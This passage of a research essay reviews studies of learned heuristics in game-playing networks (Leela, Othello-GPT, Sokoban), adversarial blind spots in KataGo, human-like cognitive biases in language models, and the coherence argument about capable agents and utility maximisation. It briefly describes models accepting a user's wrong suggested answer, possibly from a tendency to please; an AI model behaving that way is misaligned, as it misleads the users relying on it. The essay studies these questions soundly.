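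This is strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in some positions. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that it always does, and the effects were weaker when the opponent's reply did not capture the piece that had just moved. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network held some information about moves up to the player's fourth, counting the current one. The network also represented alternative lines, and when Cruz disrupted the squares involved in one line, it often switched to the other. But which components mattered depended on the pattern of captures and on whether the position was close to checkmate. Leela's look-ahead therefore resembles a general procedure in what it does, but its parts are specialised, as heuristics are.

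### Winning moves that disappear in the last layers

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, a study they revised in November 2026, asked whether Leela's network always plays the moves its look-ahead finds. They read out a choice of move at each layer by switching off the contributions of all later layers and passing the result to the part of the network that normally selects the move. They then entered these partial networks in a tournament:

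| Layers in use | Elo |
|---|---|
| None (input only) | 351 |
| 1 | 609 |
| 6 | 993 |
| 11 | 1,082 |
| 13 | 1,356 |
| 14 | 1,670 |
| All 15 | 2,268 |

Strength rises quickly over the first layers, hardly changes in the middle ones, and then rises steeply. The middle layers may still hold much information about chess despite their low ratings, since training prepared them to supply later layers rather than to choose moves. The readings are often recognisable as chess thinking. In one puzzle, readings from the input alone favour queen moves, and those from the first few layers favour captures. The reading at the seventh layer favours the winning knight sacrifice, but those at the tenth and eleventh favour a tempting queen check that loses the queen. The favoured move then changes once more, and the full network gives the sacrifice a probability of 88%.

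In other puzzles, an earlier layer has the right move but the network ends up with the wrong one. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles" and collected 8,648 difficult ones, along with 23,601 difficult puzzles that the network solved. About 87% of the solutions to the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and many led to checkmate. In 68% of cases, the network instead chose a quiet move, one that neither captures a piece nor gives check.

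A partial network could also find the right move by luck, and the 15 readings before the final one provide 15 chances for that to happen. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the tests for look-ahead on the forgotten puzzles. The same squares mattered, and a classifier could identify the player's next-but-one move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

The most direct test used 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which there were signs of look-ahead and the right move still ranked first after 14 layers. Cutting the connection that Jenner and colleagues had found removed the right move from first place in 30% of them, and cutting a similar connection as well increased this to 44%. In control tests, cutting one other connection in each of the two components did so in only 7.5%. So in many of these puzzles, look-ahead produced the answer that the last layer discarded. In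 the rest, the information may have travelled by other routes, or a simpler rule such as "consider every check" may have been enough.

Sandmann and colleagues used the hand-written evaluation terms from an old version of Stockfish to find out what replaced the winning moves. They calculated how much the moves favoured by each layer would change each term, averaged over 10,000 positions from games between chess programs. Late layers put increasing weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats, and decreasing weight on attacking.

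They then tried to reverse this shift by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to the network's internal values as it runs. They calculated the pattern from ordinary game positions to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, and added it after the 14th layer. The steered network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that they had not used to choose the settings, while random patterns helped much less.

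However, in a general set of 10,000 puzzles, steering also solved about a third of those that no layer had solved before, so it does more than restore lost answers. Nearly all the forgotten solutions begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so a network that favours such moves would get many of them right even without finding the winning line. Sandmann and colleagues tested this and found that steering by threats and the opponent's king safety worked better than those features' links to particular kinds of move would predict. A preference for safe play is therefore probably a major cause of the forgotten puzzles, but the 71.7% doesn't measure how often look-ahead had found the answer.

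### Is the preference for safety a flaw?

The preference is clearly harmful in these puzzles. Whether the network would play better without it depends on how steering affects the rest of its play. On the general set, the steered network solved 519 puzzles it had missed before and missed 129 it had solved, raising the share solved from 88.6% to 92.5%. But every puzzle has one clearly winning move, often a sacrifice, while in most positions in a real game, giving up a piece just loses it.

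Sandmann and colleagues tested steering only on puzzles, not in ordinary games. A simple further test would be a match between the steered and unsteered networks from normal opening positions. The preference would be a removable flaw if the steered network won, and a useful heuristic that fails in unusual positions if it lost.

Some indirect evidence supports the second possibility. The final layer, where most of the forgotten solutions disappear, raises the network's rating by about 600 points. Before that layer, the network had the right first move in only 77% of the puzzles it went on to solve. The final layer therefore corrected about 5,500 of these puzzles, while it lost the solution to about 3,800 in the forgotten set. But it does much more than make play safer, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to caution.

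Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether training had taught the network to avoid these winning moves. The network learns to predict how often search explores each move, so they ran the same search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, the search devoted 93% of its exploration to the right move. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the solutions. They probably never did, so the network applied a habit that had worked in more ordinary positions, much as people do when they misjudge distance in haze.

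When Leela plays as a complete program, search corrects most of the errors. At each step it explores the move with the highest score,

score = Q + cP√N / (1 + n),

where Q is the average value of the positions it has found after the move, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of times search has explored it, N is the total for all moves, and c controls how much the network's first impression counts.

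Suppose c is 2, and a quiet move has a probability of 60% and an average value of 0.1. Search has tried a sacrifice once and valued it at 0. If the network gave the sacrifice a probability of 30%, search would return to it after about five explorations. At 5%, it would take about 36. The network's bias toward safe moves therefore delays the discovery but doesn't prevent it. Once search finds that the sacrifice wins, the move's Q rises and its initial probability matters much less.

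The real program follows this pattern. By definition, it solves none of the forgotten puzzles without search. It finds the right first move in 54% of them when its search is limited to eight positions, in 92% when the limit is 128, and in 99% when it is 2,048.

Search can also replace most of what the final layer contributes on the solved puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues tested a version that took its move probabilities from the 14th layer but still evaluated positions with the full network. Its score for the right first move rose from 77% without search to 98.6% when it could search up to eight positions. Search is a general method, but using it to replace this part of the learned heuristic takes up to eight times as many runs of the network. The final layer therefore saves meaningful time for a program that must move quickly, but little for one that will examine thousands of positions anyway.

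### Local rules in Othello and plans in Sokoban

Leela combines look-ahead with heuristics, but other game-playing networks seem to rely more heavily on one of the two. Othello-GPT is a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A legal move traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. The network learned from lists of moves in random games, without being given a board or the rules, but researchers can read the state of each square from its internal values.

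The network seems to work out this board from many local rules. One neuron becomes active when a player has just moved to A4 and B4 and C4 are occupied, and it makes the network more likely to treat B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the opponent. This rule covers only that part of the board. It is sometimes wrong, and other neurons then correct the result in later layers. Another 610 neurons detect arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. Switching off such neurons in the middle layers changes the probability of the move by only about 1.5% on average, as we would expect if many rules each had a small effect.

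Evidence also suggests that Othello-GPT is more than a bag of unrelated heuristics. When researchers edit its internal representation of the board, it predicts moves that are legal on the edited board, so the local rules feed into one shared model of the game. Many of these rules also have the same form, each covering a certain number of discs in a certain direction with a disc of the other colour at the end. A complete set of such rules would be the rule of Othello written out separately for each square and direction.

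Li and colleagues tested whether the network could generalise by removing every game with one of the four possible first moves from the training data. The network still predicted legal moves almost perfectly in games that began that way. This rules out the explanation that it had memorised a list of games. It could still have been using local rules, since the same local patterns soon appear whatever the first move was.

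The design of the network may also make a simpler method hard to implement. A person follows a game by updating the board after each move. Othello-GPT finishes computing the board state only in its later layers, and its earlier layers can't use that result when they process the next move. It therefore has to recompute much of the board after each move, in only eight layers. Nobody has ruled out that it also contains a more compact algorithm, but about one in 10,000 of its predicted moves is illegal, whereas a short program for the rules of Othello would never predict an illegal move.

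Networks that play Sokoban provide clearer evidence of a general procedure. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network on it by rewarding success, without giving it any search procedure. The network processes each position several times with the same weights, passing its results from one round to the next. When the researchers gave it extra rounds before its first move, it solved more levels.

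Two later studies, which Sandmann and colleagues cite as evidence of learned planning, looked inside networks of this kind. Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) read planned box movements from the network's internal values and changed its behaviour by altering the plan. Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) worked out part of how the network plans. It marks squares with the planned direction of a box's movement, extends these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and erases stretches that run into obstacles so that another path can form.

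Each of these steps is as local as the rules in Othello-GPT. But the Sokoban network applies the same steps at every square and repeats them, so they can build long plans. Part of this difference probably comes from the networks' designs rather than from what they had to learn. Training is more likely to produce a reusable procedure in a network that can run the same step many times.

### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

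Programs that combine search with learned judgement can still have serious gaps. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. In 2022 Tony Wang and colleagues trained programs specifically to beat it, and these won 97% of their games against it despite being weak at ordinary Go. Their wins depended on cyclic patterns, in which a group of stones forms a closed loop. KataGo badly misjudges whether such groups are in danger, but people can easily learn to recognise the problem.

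Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first, which KataGo's developers had already tried, added cyclic positions to its training. Those versions played well against the original opponent, but a newly trained opponent still beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games. For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo and training its opponent for nine rounds. The final version could beat all the earlier opponents, but it lost 42% of its games against the last one. It also lost 81% against an opponent they trained separately, although KataGo had less time to search in those games. The third defence used a different type of network, which had the same weakness.

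The new opponents mostly used variations of the same cyclic pattern. The differences look minor to people, who find the variations about equally easy to handle. KataGo had apparently learned to counter the particular shapes it had met without learning what they had in common. A collection of narrow rules would behave this way, but the behavior is hard to explain if a general reasoner is judging the position.

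Search did not solve the problem either. The May 2024 and ninth-round versions of KataGo lost games to their latest opponents while using more than 65,000 rounds of search per move, though 64 are enough for superhuman play. The forgotten chess puzzles help explain why. Leela's network rates a winning sacrifice as unlikely but usually evaluates the resulting position correctly, so search soon finds the win. Most of the search failures occurred because the network also evaluated the position after the right move as lost. KataGo probably has this second problem with cyclic groups. Searching further helps little if the network makes the same mistake in most of the positions it reaches.

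Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play training is a likely reason the error survived, since an opponent with the same blind spot rarely exploits it. Programs trained this way can also learn basic knowledge late. Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero mastered much else before it understood ladders, long sequences of forced captures that human beginners learn early.

KataGo is a narrow program, so its failures are weak evidence of how a system that can reason in words would cope. A beginner can learn the danger of cyclic groups from a few sentences of explanation, which KataGo can't use. The program is also unusually easy to exploit because it doesn't learn during the games that expose its weaknesses. No human champion would play thousands of games against the same opponent without adapting, so we don't know how many blind spots of this kind people have.

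## Do human-like biases fade as models improve?

Researchers had to train a program to beat KataGo before they found its blind spot. Human biases are easier to look for in language models, because psychologists have catalogued them for more than fifty years and researchers can give the models the same tests. If these biases are removable flaws, they should disappear as models become more capable.

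### What counts as a human-like quirk

A model shows a human-like quirk when a feature that should not matter shifts its answer in the same direction as it shifts people's. In one test of anchoring, a model plays a manager and is asked how much to allocate to some purpose. In another version, the model is first asked whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. In people, anchoring pulls the answer towards 74%.

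Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, measures the shift with the score

s = k(T − C) / (n − 1).

T is the average position of the model's choices on a scale of n options when the irrelevant feature is present, and C is the average when it is absent. k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a shift in the same direction as the human bias gives a positive score. For example, suppose there are 11 options, from 0% to 100%, and mentioning 74% raises the average answer from 40% to 56%. That is a shift of 1.6 steps out of 10, so the score is 0.16.

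A model that ignored the number would score zero. A model that moved away from it by the same amount would score −0.16, so it would be just as sensitive to the number but no longer human-like. Averages can also hide sensitivity, because a model that scores 0.3 on half the questions and −0.3 on the rest averages zero. Researchers therefore need to look at the size of the shifts as well as their direction.

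It isn't always clear whether a feature is irrelevant. A treatment with 90% survival is the same as one with 10% mortality, but Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi point out in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (2026) that a doctor may choose the wording based on the alternatives. A patient who responds to the wording could then be picking up real information. In an experiment the wording carries no such information, but a habit that is useful in real conversations may still affect the model's answer.

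### Three possible origins

A model might copy a bias from human text during pretraining. If so, fine-tuning on different instruction data should leave much of the bias in place, although training that specifically penalises it might remove it. The bias might instead come from limited computation, as in the resource-rational explanation of anchoring, and should then shrink when the model reasons for longer. Later training could also introduce a bias, perhaps because human raters like a certain kind of answer. The pretrained model should then not have the bias, and developers could avoid it by changing the later training.

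Early evidence suggested that later stages of training contribute to human-like biases. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that three human biases were stronger in models after instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of instructions and good responses. One was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable.

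In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) later tested whether a model's biases come from its pretraining or its instruction data. They tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own instruction data and on each other's, repeated every run with three random seeds, and measured 32 biases. Models with the same pretrained base had more similar biases than models tuned on the same data, which suggests that the instruction data did not determine the biases.

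The grouping was loose, however. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means perfectly separate groups, grouping the models by pretrained base scored 0.10, compared with 0.03 for grouping by instruction data and 0.01 for random grouping. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had tuned.

Instruction tuning brought out belief bias in T5 and OLMo, but the direction of the bias depended mainly on the pretrained model. On one test, T5 scored about zero before tuning and 0.50 afterwards, while OLMo went from about zero to −0.32. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most of the T5 models were still biased in one direction and most of the OLMo models in the other. This doesn't prove that the biases came from human text, because T5 and OLMo differ in design as well as training data. Both models are also small, and the main experiment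 used a tuning method that takes less compute than full tuning.

Some biases seem to come from later training. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas however the question was worded, which people did not do. The psychology news site PsyPost reports that the study compared three versions of Llama 3.1, and that only the one tuned as a chatbot had this bias. The other two were the pretrained version and one tuned on data from psychology experiments. The chatbot version was also the only one with a bias towards inaction, which people share. A bias can therefore look human even if the model didn't get it directly from human text.

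### The errors that vanished in ChatGPT

An early result seemed to show that human-like biases fade as models improve. In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave OpenAI's models puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. For example, a potato and a camera together cost $1.40, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. Many people say the camera costs 40 cents, but the right answer is 20 cents.

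The smallest models rarely made this kind of mistake, because they mostly failed to understand the question. As the models improved, they fell for the trap more often than people did, and then the errors nearly disappeared. The preprint, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, first posted in 2022, gives the results for 150 such puzzles:

| | Tempting wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
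| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 80% | 5% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 15% | 59% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0% | 96% |
| People | 55% | 38% |

The ChatGPT models usually wrote out their reasoning, but this doesn't seem to fully explain the improvement. When Hagendorff and colleagues asked for the shortest possible answer with no explanation, ChatGPT-4 still got 88% right.

Another of their experiments suggests what may have replaced the error. In one type of puzzle, 7 people take 7 hours to tailor 7 jackets, and the model has to work out how long 4 people would take to tailor 4 jackets. GPT-3 solved only 2% of these puzzles at first, but 92% after seeing two solved examples. The answer is always the time given in the puzzle, so the model could have succeeded just by repeating it. If it did, it replaced a bad rule of thumb with one that fit these puzzles better, which doesn't require general reasoning.

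ChatGPT may also have trained on many similar puzzles. Hagendorff and colleagues thought such training was less likely to explain its success on questions with varied false premises, such as where whales have their gills. GPT-3 answered 72% of these as if the premise were true, while ChatGPT-4 answered 88% correctly.

Other biases from the same period did not fade. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) compared older, smaller and larger models up to the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3. But the stronger models were more rational on questions about beliefs, such as estimating probabilities. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten belief questions correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten.

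On questions about preferences, the stronger models answered more like people. In one question, you receive $1,000 and choose between a sure $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. In another, you receive $2,000 and choose between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. The possible final amounts are the same, but most people take the sure option in the first case and gamble in the second. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of the six preference questions, and Claude 3 Opus gave it to four. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings is partly responsible. If so, improving a model can strengthen a human bias as well as weaken it.

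### Does longer reasoning reduce bias?

Kraishan tested whether models become less biased when they reason for longer. The study used 30 short management scenarios, five for each of six biases, and seven models from four families, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Kraishan paired each reasoning model with either a similar model that did not write out its reasoning or the same model with reasoning switched off. Kraishan asked each model every question ten times per setting, making 12,350 calls in total.

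Kraishan also recorded how much reasoning the models actually did, measured in tokens, the word fragments that models process. Claude's reasoning rose from zero to an average of 620 tokens as the permitted length increased. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every setting above zero, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the limit. A study that recorded only the permitted length would have greatly overstated how much the amount of reasoning varied.

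The reasoning models were not less biased than their counterparts. Their scores, ignoring direction, averaged 0.031 higher, which could easily be due to chance (p = .157). The 95% interval ran from −0.010 to 0.074, so any average benefit from reasoning was probably small compared with typical scores of 0.24 to 0.30. Bias also did not reliably decline in any model as it reasoned more. Claude is the best test of this because its reasoning varied most clearly with the setting.

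The direction of the biases was more surprising:

| Bias | Typical human pattern | Average score | Result in the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Estimates move towards a number just mentioned | +0.163 | Human direction |
| Availability | Events that are easy to recall seem more likely | −0.035 | No clear effect |
| Escalation of commitment | People persist with a failing project they have invested in | −0.070 | Opposite in all seven, but uncertain |
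| Confirmation | People favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.139 | Opposite in all seven, but uncertain |
| Framing | Choices change when the same outcomes appear as gains or losses | −0.336 | Reliably opposite |
| Loss aversion | Losses count for more than equal gains | −0.586 | Opposite in all seven, but uncertain |

Only anchoring went in the same direction as in humans. Kraishan also tried a one-line instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering, which lowered anchoring in all five anchoring scenarios. The average reduction was 0.015, less than a tenth of the effect, and fell just short of statistical significance (p = .057).

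Most of these results are tentative because the study used five scenarios per bias. The loss-aversion result is also hard to interpret. Kraishan suggests that an agent maximising its expected winnings would produce the same result. If so, the two versions of those questions must differ in something relevant, and a negative score would not show a bias. Framing is therefore the best evidence of a reversed bias. The models are also well behind the best ones of December 2026, so the study can't rule out that much longer reasoning would help a stronger model.

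### Non-human is not the same as unbiased

The framing result shows why losing human-like quirks is a poor measure of rationality. People usually find a treatment more attractive when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate. A model with the reverse tendency would pass a test for the human pattern alone, yet its advice would still depend on how the doctor described the treatment.

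In 2024, *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* reported that most of the models' wrong answers to classic reasoning problems did not match the usual human mistakes. GPT-3.5 made human-like errors most often, but in only 21.7% of its responses.

Resistance to anchors is not a reliable sign of good judgement. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) asked models to count errors, sometimes after suggesting a number. GPT-5.4 scored 1.93 on an index of sensitivity to suggestions that were too low, compared with 0.75 for the older GPT-4o. Two Gemini models hardly responded to the suggestions, but they kept undercounting even when the prompt gave a number. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models can resist an anchor when they are confidently wrong, while less confident models remain susceptible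 even when they are accurate. An uncertain person has good reason to give a suggested number some weight, so ignoring one should not by itself count as an improvement.

Anchors don't always pull a model's judgments toward them, either. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) studied models looking for security flaws in software. Anchoring shifted judgments in the expected direction in six models and in the opposite direction in a GPT model. In an eighth model, Mistral, the direction depended on the type of anchor.

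### Newer models that search for evidence

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested ten models, including the much newer Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models answered questions by searching a small set of documents, some of which supported a wrong answer. The questions were about fictional events, so the models couldn't recall the right answers from training.

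In one experiment, Xiao and Yu changed only the order of the first search results. When the document supporting the wrong answer came first, Opus 5 gave that answer 26 percentage points more often, and GPT-5.6 Sol 45.5 points more often. They detected the effect in nine of the ten models, and missing responses left the result for Fable 5 uncertain. The effect almost disappeared when they supplied all the evidence at once.

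This apparent anchoring may be partly a sensible response to limited evidence. In Xiao and Yu's example, three documents supported the right answer and two supported the wrong one, but the models could make only three searches or document openings. A model that searched once and opened both of the conflicting documents on the first page had no actions left and had read one document for each answer. Search rank was then a plausible way to break the tie, because real search engines usually put better sources first. With all five documents available, the model could find more support for the right answer.

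Opus 5 often stopped earlier than that. It never gave the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it opened the document supporting the right one, but it gave the wrong answer in 43% of the trials where it didn't. Opening one more document would probably have prevented many of these errors.

In another experiment, the models received a record of ten steps of fruitless work. Eight of the nine models tested were then less likely to change their approach than after an equally long record of neutral work. People also persist with failing projects, and psychologists often explain this partly by a desire to justify one's own decisions. But the models persisted about as much when the prompt attributed the work to somebody else, so their persistence probably has a different cause.

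The clearest difference between models appeared when the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the model to check it. Opus 5 and two other Claude models were about as accurate as without the suggestion. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 42 points, mainly because it found less of the opposing evidence. It never followed the suggestion in the 66 trials in which it opened a document against it. An instruction to look for contrary evidence made Sol more accurate, but the same instruction lowered MiniMax M2.5's accuracy by 10.5 points.

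Sonnet 4.6 resisted the suggestion much better than the newer and stronger Sol, so general capability can't be the main explanation. Differences in how companies train their models probably matter more. Xiao and Yu also note that following the user's guess could reflect trust in the user or a tendency to please, rather than confirmation bias.

### Does removing a bias cost ability?

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much ability two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, lost when their biases were reduced. The researchers found patterns in the models' internal activations that distinguished prompts encouraging a bias from prompts discouraging it. Steering the models against those patterns reduced the share of biased responses by 26% to 32%.

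Steering Llama against biases lowered its scores on 25 tests of ability by less than one percentage point on average. Steering Qwen against social biases or a preference for whichever option came first also lowered its scores only slightly, but steering it against biases of judgement, such as anchoring and sunk cost, lowered them by 19 points.

Qwen's loss may reflect damage from the steering rather than a need for biases of judgement. The steering was about ten times as strong as that used for Qwen's preference for the first option, and it started at the first layer. Random patterns reduced bias almost as well as the ones Huang and colleagues had identified. A disturbed network may give similar answers to two versions of a question because it responds less to details of any kind. Llama's result is more encouraging, but it has the same problem, so it doesn't show that the steering removed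 one specific bias.

Telling models to avoid bias greatly reduced their preference for the first option but made biases of judgement slightly worse. A general warning against rules of thumb may also disrupt some that were working.

Training can also hide a bias without removing it. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) argues that this has happened with many social biases. It cites a 2024 study in which models described African Americans positively when asked directly, but assigned speakers to lower-status jobs more often when the same content was in African American English instead of Standard American English. The paper says that such hidden biases have often grown from one generation of models to the next, though much of its evidence comes from models that are now old. A model that passes the best-known tests may still show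 the bias in situations that don't resemble a test.

### Which biases look removable

The best candidates for removal are errors on questions with a clear right answer that training can reward. The puzzle errors disappeared as the models became more capable, so the errors were not necessary for competence. Neglect of base rates, as in the engineers and lawyers problem, is probably removable too, since the stronger models in Bini and colleagues' study answered most belief questions rationally. Accepting a user's wrong guess also looks removable, because Opus 5 searches competently without doing it.

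Anchoring has lasted longer, and more reasoning did not reliably reduce it. Its strength still varies so much between models that strong anchoring can't be essential. But some sensitivity to suggested numbers and the order of search results is useful when better evidence is scarce, so training a model to ignore them completely might make it worse at ordinary tasks.

Kraishan's models did not show framing, loss aversion or escalation of commitment in the human direction, but nobody has demonstrated that a recent model can lose the underlying sensitivity and keep its abilities. A good test would train a current model to give the same answer to both versions of many such questions, then check it on new kinds of question and measure its general performance. Biases without a human counterpart are even harder to assess because psychologists haven't catalogued them. Researchers can find some by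 changing details that should not matter and checking whether the answers change, but they first have to guess which details to change.

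## Does capability force an agent towards a single consistent goal?

A model that recommends a treatment when given its survival rate, but rejects it when given the equivalent mortality rate, is inconsistent. Some AI safety researchers argue that a sufficiently capable agent would not stay inconsistent, because inconsistency would make it lose things it wants. If they are right, such inconsistencies should disappear as AI improves, leaving an agent that has one goal and reasons accurately about how to reach it.

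This coherence argument has two well-known sources. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that self-improving systems will be driven to represent their goals as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number according to how much the agent wants it. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, explained the reasoning through a series of examples. In outline, the argument runs:

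1. An agent with inconsistent preferences will, in some situations, give up something it values and get nothing for it.
2. A sufficiently capable agent will avoid or repair the patterns of choice that lead to such losses.
3. An agent with no such patterns left chooses as if it were maximising expected utility.
4. An agent that maximises expected utility pursues one goal.

If all four premises are true, a sufficiently capable agent will pursue one goal.

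### Paying to go in circles

Yudkowsky imagines a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion, and who will pay one cent to swap any slice for one they prefer. Starting with a slice of mushroom, the diner pays a cent for pineapple, another for onion, and a third to get back to mushroom. They have lost three cents and are willing to make the same trades again, so after a hundred rounds they would have lost $3.

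Philosophers call this a money pump. No utility function can describe the diner's preferences, because u(onion) > u(pineapple) > u(mushroom) > u(onion) would make the value of onion pizza greater than itself. Circular preferences can cause losses even without a swindler. In an example that Yudkowsky takes from Omohundro, someone prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and wastes a lot of time on taxi rides.

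An agent has choice coherence when one utility function can describe all its choices. An outsider can test for it by watching what someone buys. Suppose apples cost $2 and oranges $1 on Monday, and a shopper buys four apples and one orange for $9. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys one apple and four oranges, again for $9. Each basket would have cost only $6 on the other day, so the shopper could have saved $6 in total by swapping the days.

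*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes a general version of this test, based on a theorem economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967. If a shopper always wants more of something, a finite list of their purchases fits some utility function if and only if it contains no such loop of any length.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms

Most choices have uncertain results, so a theory of consistent choice also needs probabilities. An option's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Suppose an apple is worth 1 to you, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. Someone offers to trade your apple for a coin toss that gets you an orange on heads or three plums on tails. The gamble is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, more than the apple's 1, so you should accept.

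In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit this formula, for some utility function, if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The diner's preferences break this rule.
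- **Independence:** mixing the same third possibility into two options doesn't change which is better. Someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, then a gamble between A and C is better than B when the chance of A is high enough, and worse when it is low enough.

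### Can an agent break the axioms safely?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), argues that no theorem shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk pointless losses, as the coherence argument requires. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof connects expected utility to four axioms and does not involve losses.

Other results concern sure losses, but only those that come from faulty beliefs. Someone who gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads and 70 cents for one that pays $1 on tails. They lose 30 cents however the coin lands. To avoid this, they need probabilities that add up properly, but they can still have any preferences. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky also cites, connects expected utility with avoiding inferior strategies,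 but Thornley points out that it assumes the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

An agent that has to choose between two options can still have incomplete preferences. Thornley gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, where you might not prefer either. If you were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg. If the dollar makes no difference, you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and your preferences are incomplete.

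Such a gap can cost you money. Suppose you can either take the egg now or move on to a second choice, between taking the album and paying a dollar for the egg. You don't prefer the egg to the album, so you might move on. You don't prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar either, so you might then pay a dollar for the egg you could have had for free.

Thornley's solution is a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. Having turned down the egg, you would take the album. Thornley also shows that this policy never makes you act against your preferences if two conditions hold. First, whenever you prefer A to B and B to C, you also prefer A to C. Second, you can foresee both the offers and your own later choices. Suppose the second choice is between Y and Z, and the policy rules out Y because it is worse than the egg. You then have to take Z, which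 would be a problem only if Z were worse than Y. But then Z would also be worse than the egg, and you would have taken the egg at the start because you could foresee ending up with Z.

One critic commented on the post that completeness is a reasonable assumption, and fairly asked for a realistic example of a powerful, useful system without it. Thornley replied that an example was in progress. The policy also requires an agent to remember what it has turned down. If the agent doesn't know which offers are coming, it may find that everything still available is worse than something it gave up. Still, an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid pointless losses without maximising expected utility, at least when it knows which offers are coming, so the third premise is false as a general claim.

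Incomplete preferences can also look like mistakes. If an experimenter makes you choose, you might pick the egg over the album one day, and the album over the egg plus a dollar the next. Since you presumably prefer the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, your choices seem circular. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes this point about the human preferences that developers collect to train AI. People usually have to pick one of two answers, which can make a fully rational person appear less rational than they are.

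The case for the continuity axiom also has a gap. The philosopher Adam Bales notes that nobody has produced a sure-loss argument for it. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid even the tiniest chance of some disaster. That may be a strange way to spend money, but the agent gets a little safety in return for each penny.

### Would anyone exploit the agent?

Even a real inconsistency harms an agent only when circumstances expose it. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's paper, points out that an agent may lose assets in certain circumstances without having any drive to become an expected utility maximiser.

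Bales develops this objection by arguing that an AI's preferences can be exploited only by someone who knows what they are, wants to take advantage of them and can offer the right trades. Consistent preferences also give little protection against most real exploitation, which works through false information, superior knowledge or threats. The effort of making an AI consistent might therefore do more good if it went into teaching the AI about financial markets, for example.

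Bales's best example is the company board. Suppose three directors rank three plans, X, Y and Z. One ranks them XYZ, another YZX, and the third ZXY. Each director is consistent, but majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies face strong competition and still make decisions by majority vote, so either the losses from this inconsistency are small or voting has advantages that outweigh them.

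However, many losses happen without an exploiter. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a hospital administrator could spend $1 million on a liver transplant that would save one child, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that would save three people. An administrator who pays for the transplant and turns down the machine could save two more lives and have $900,000 left over by swapping those choices. If no reallocation of money would save more lives, the administrator must be acting as if each life had a consistent price, apart from complications with options too large for the budget. Any agent that divides a limited resource among several uses faces the same pressure to be consistent.

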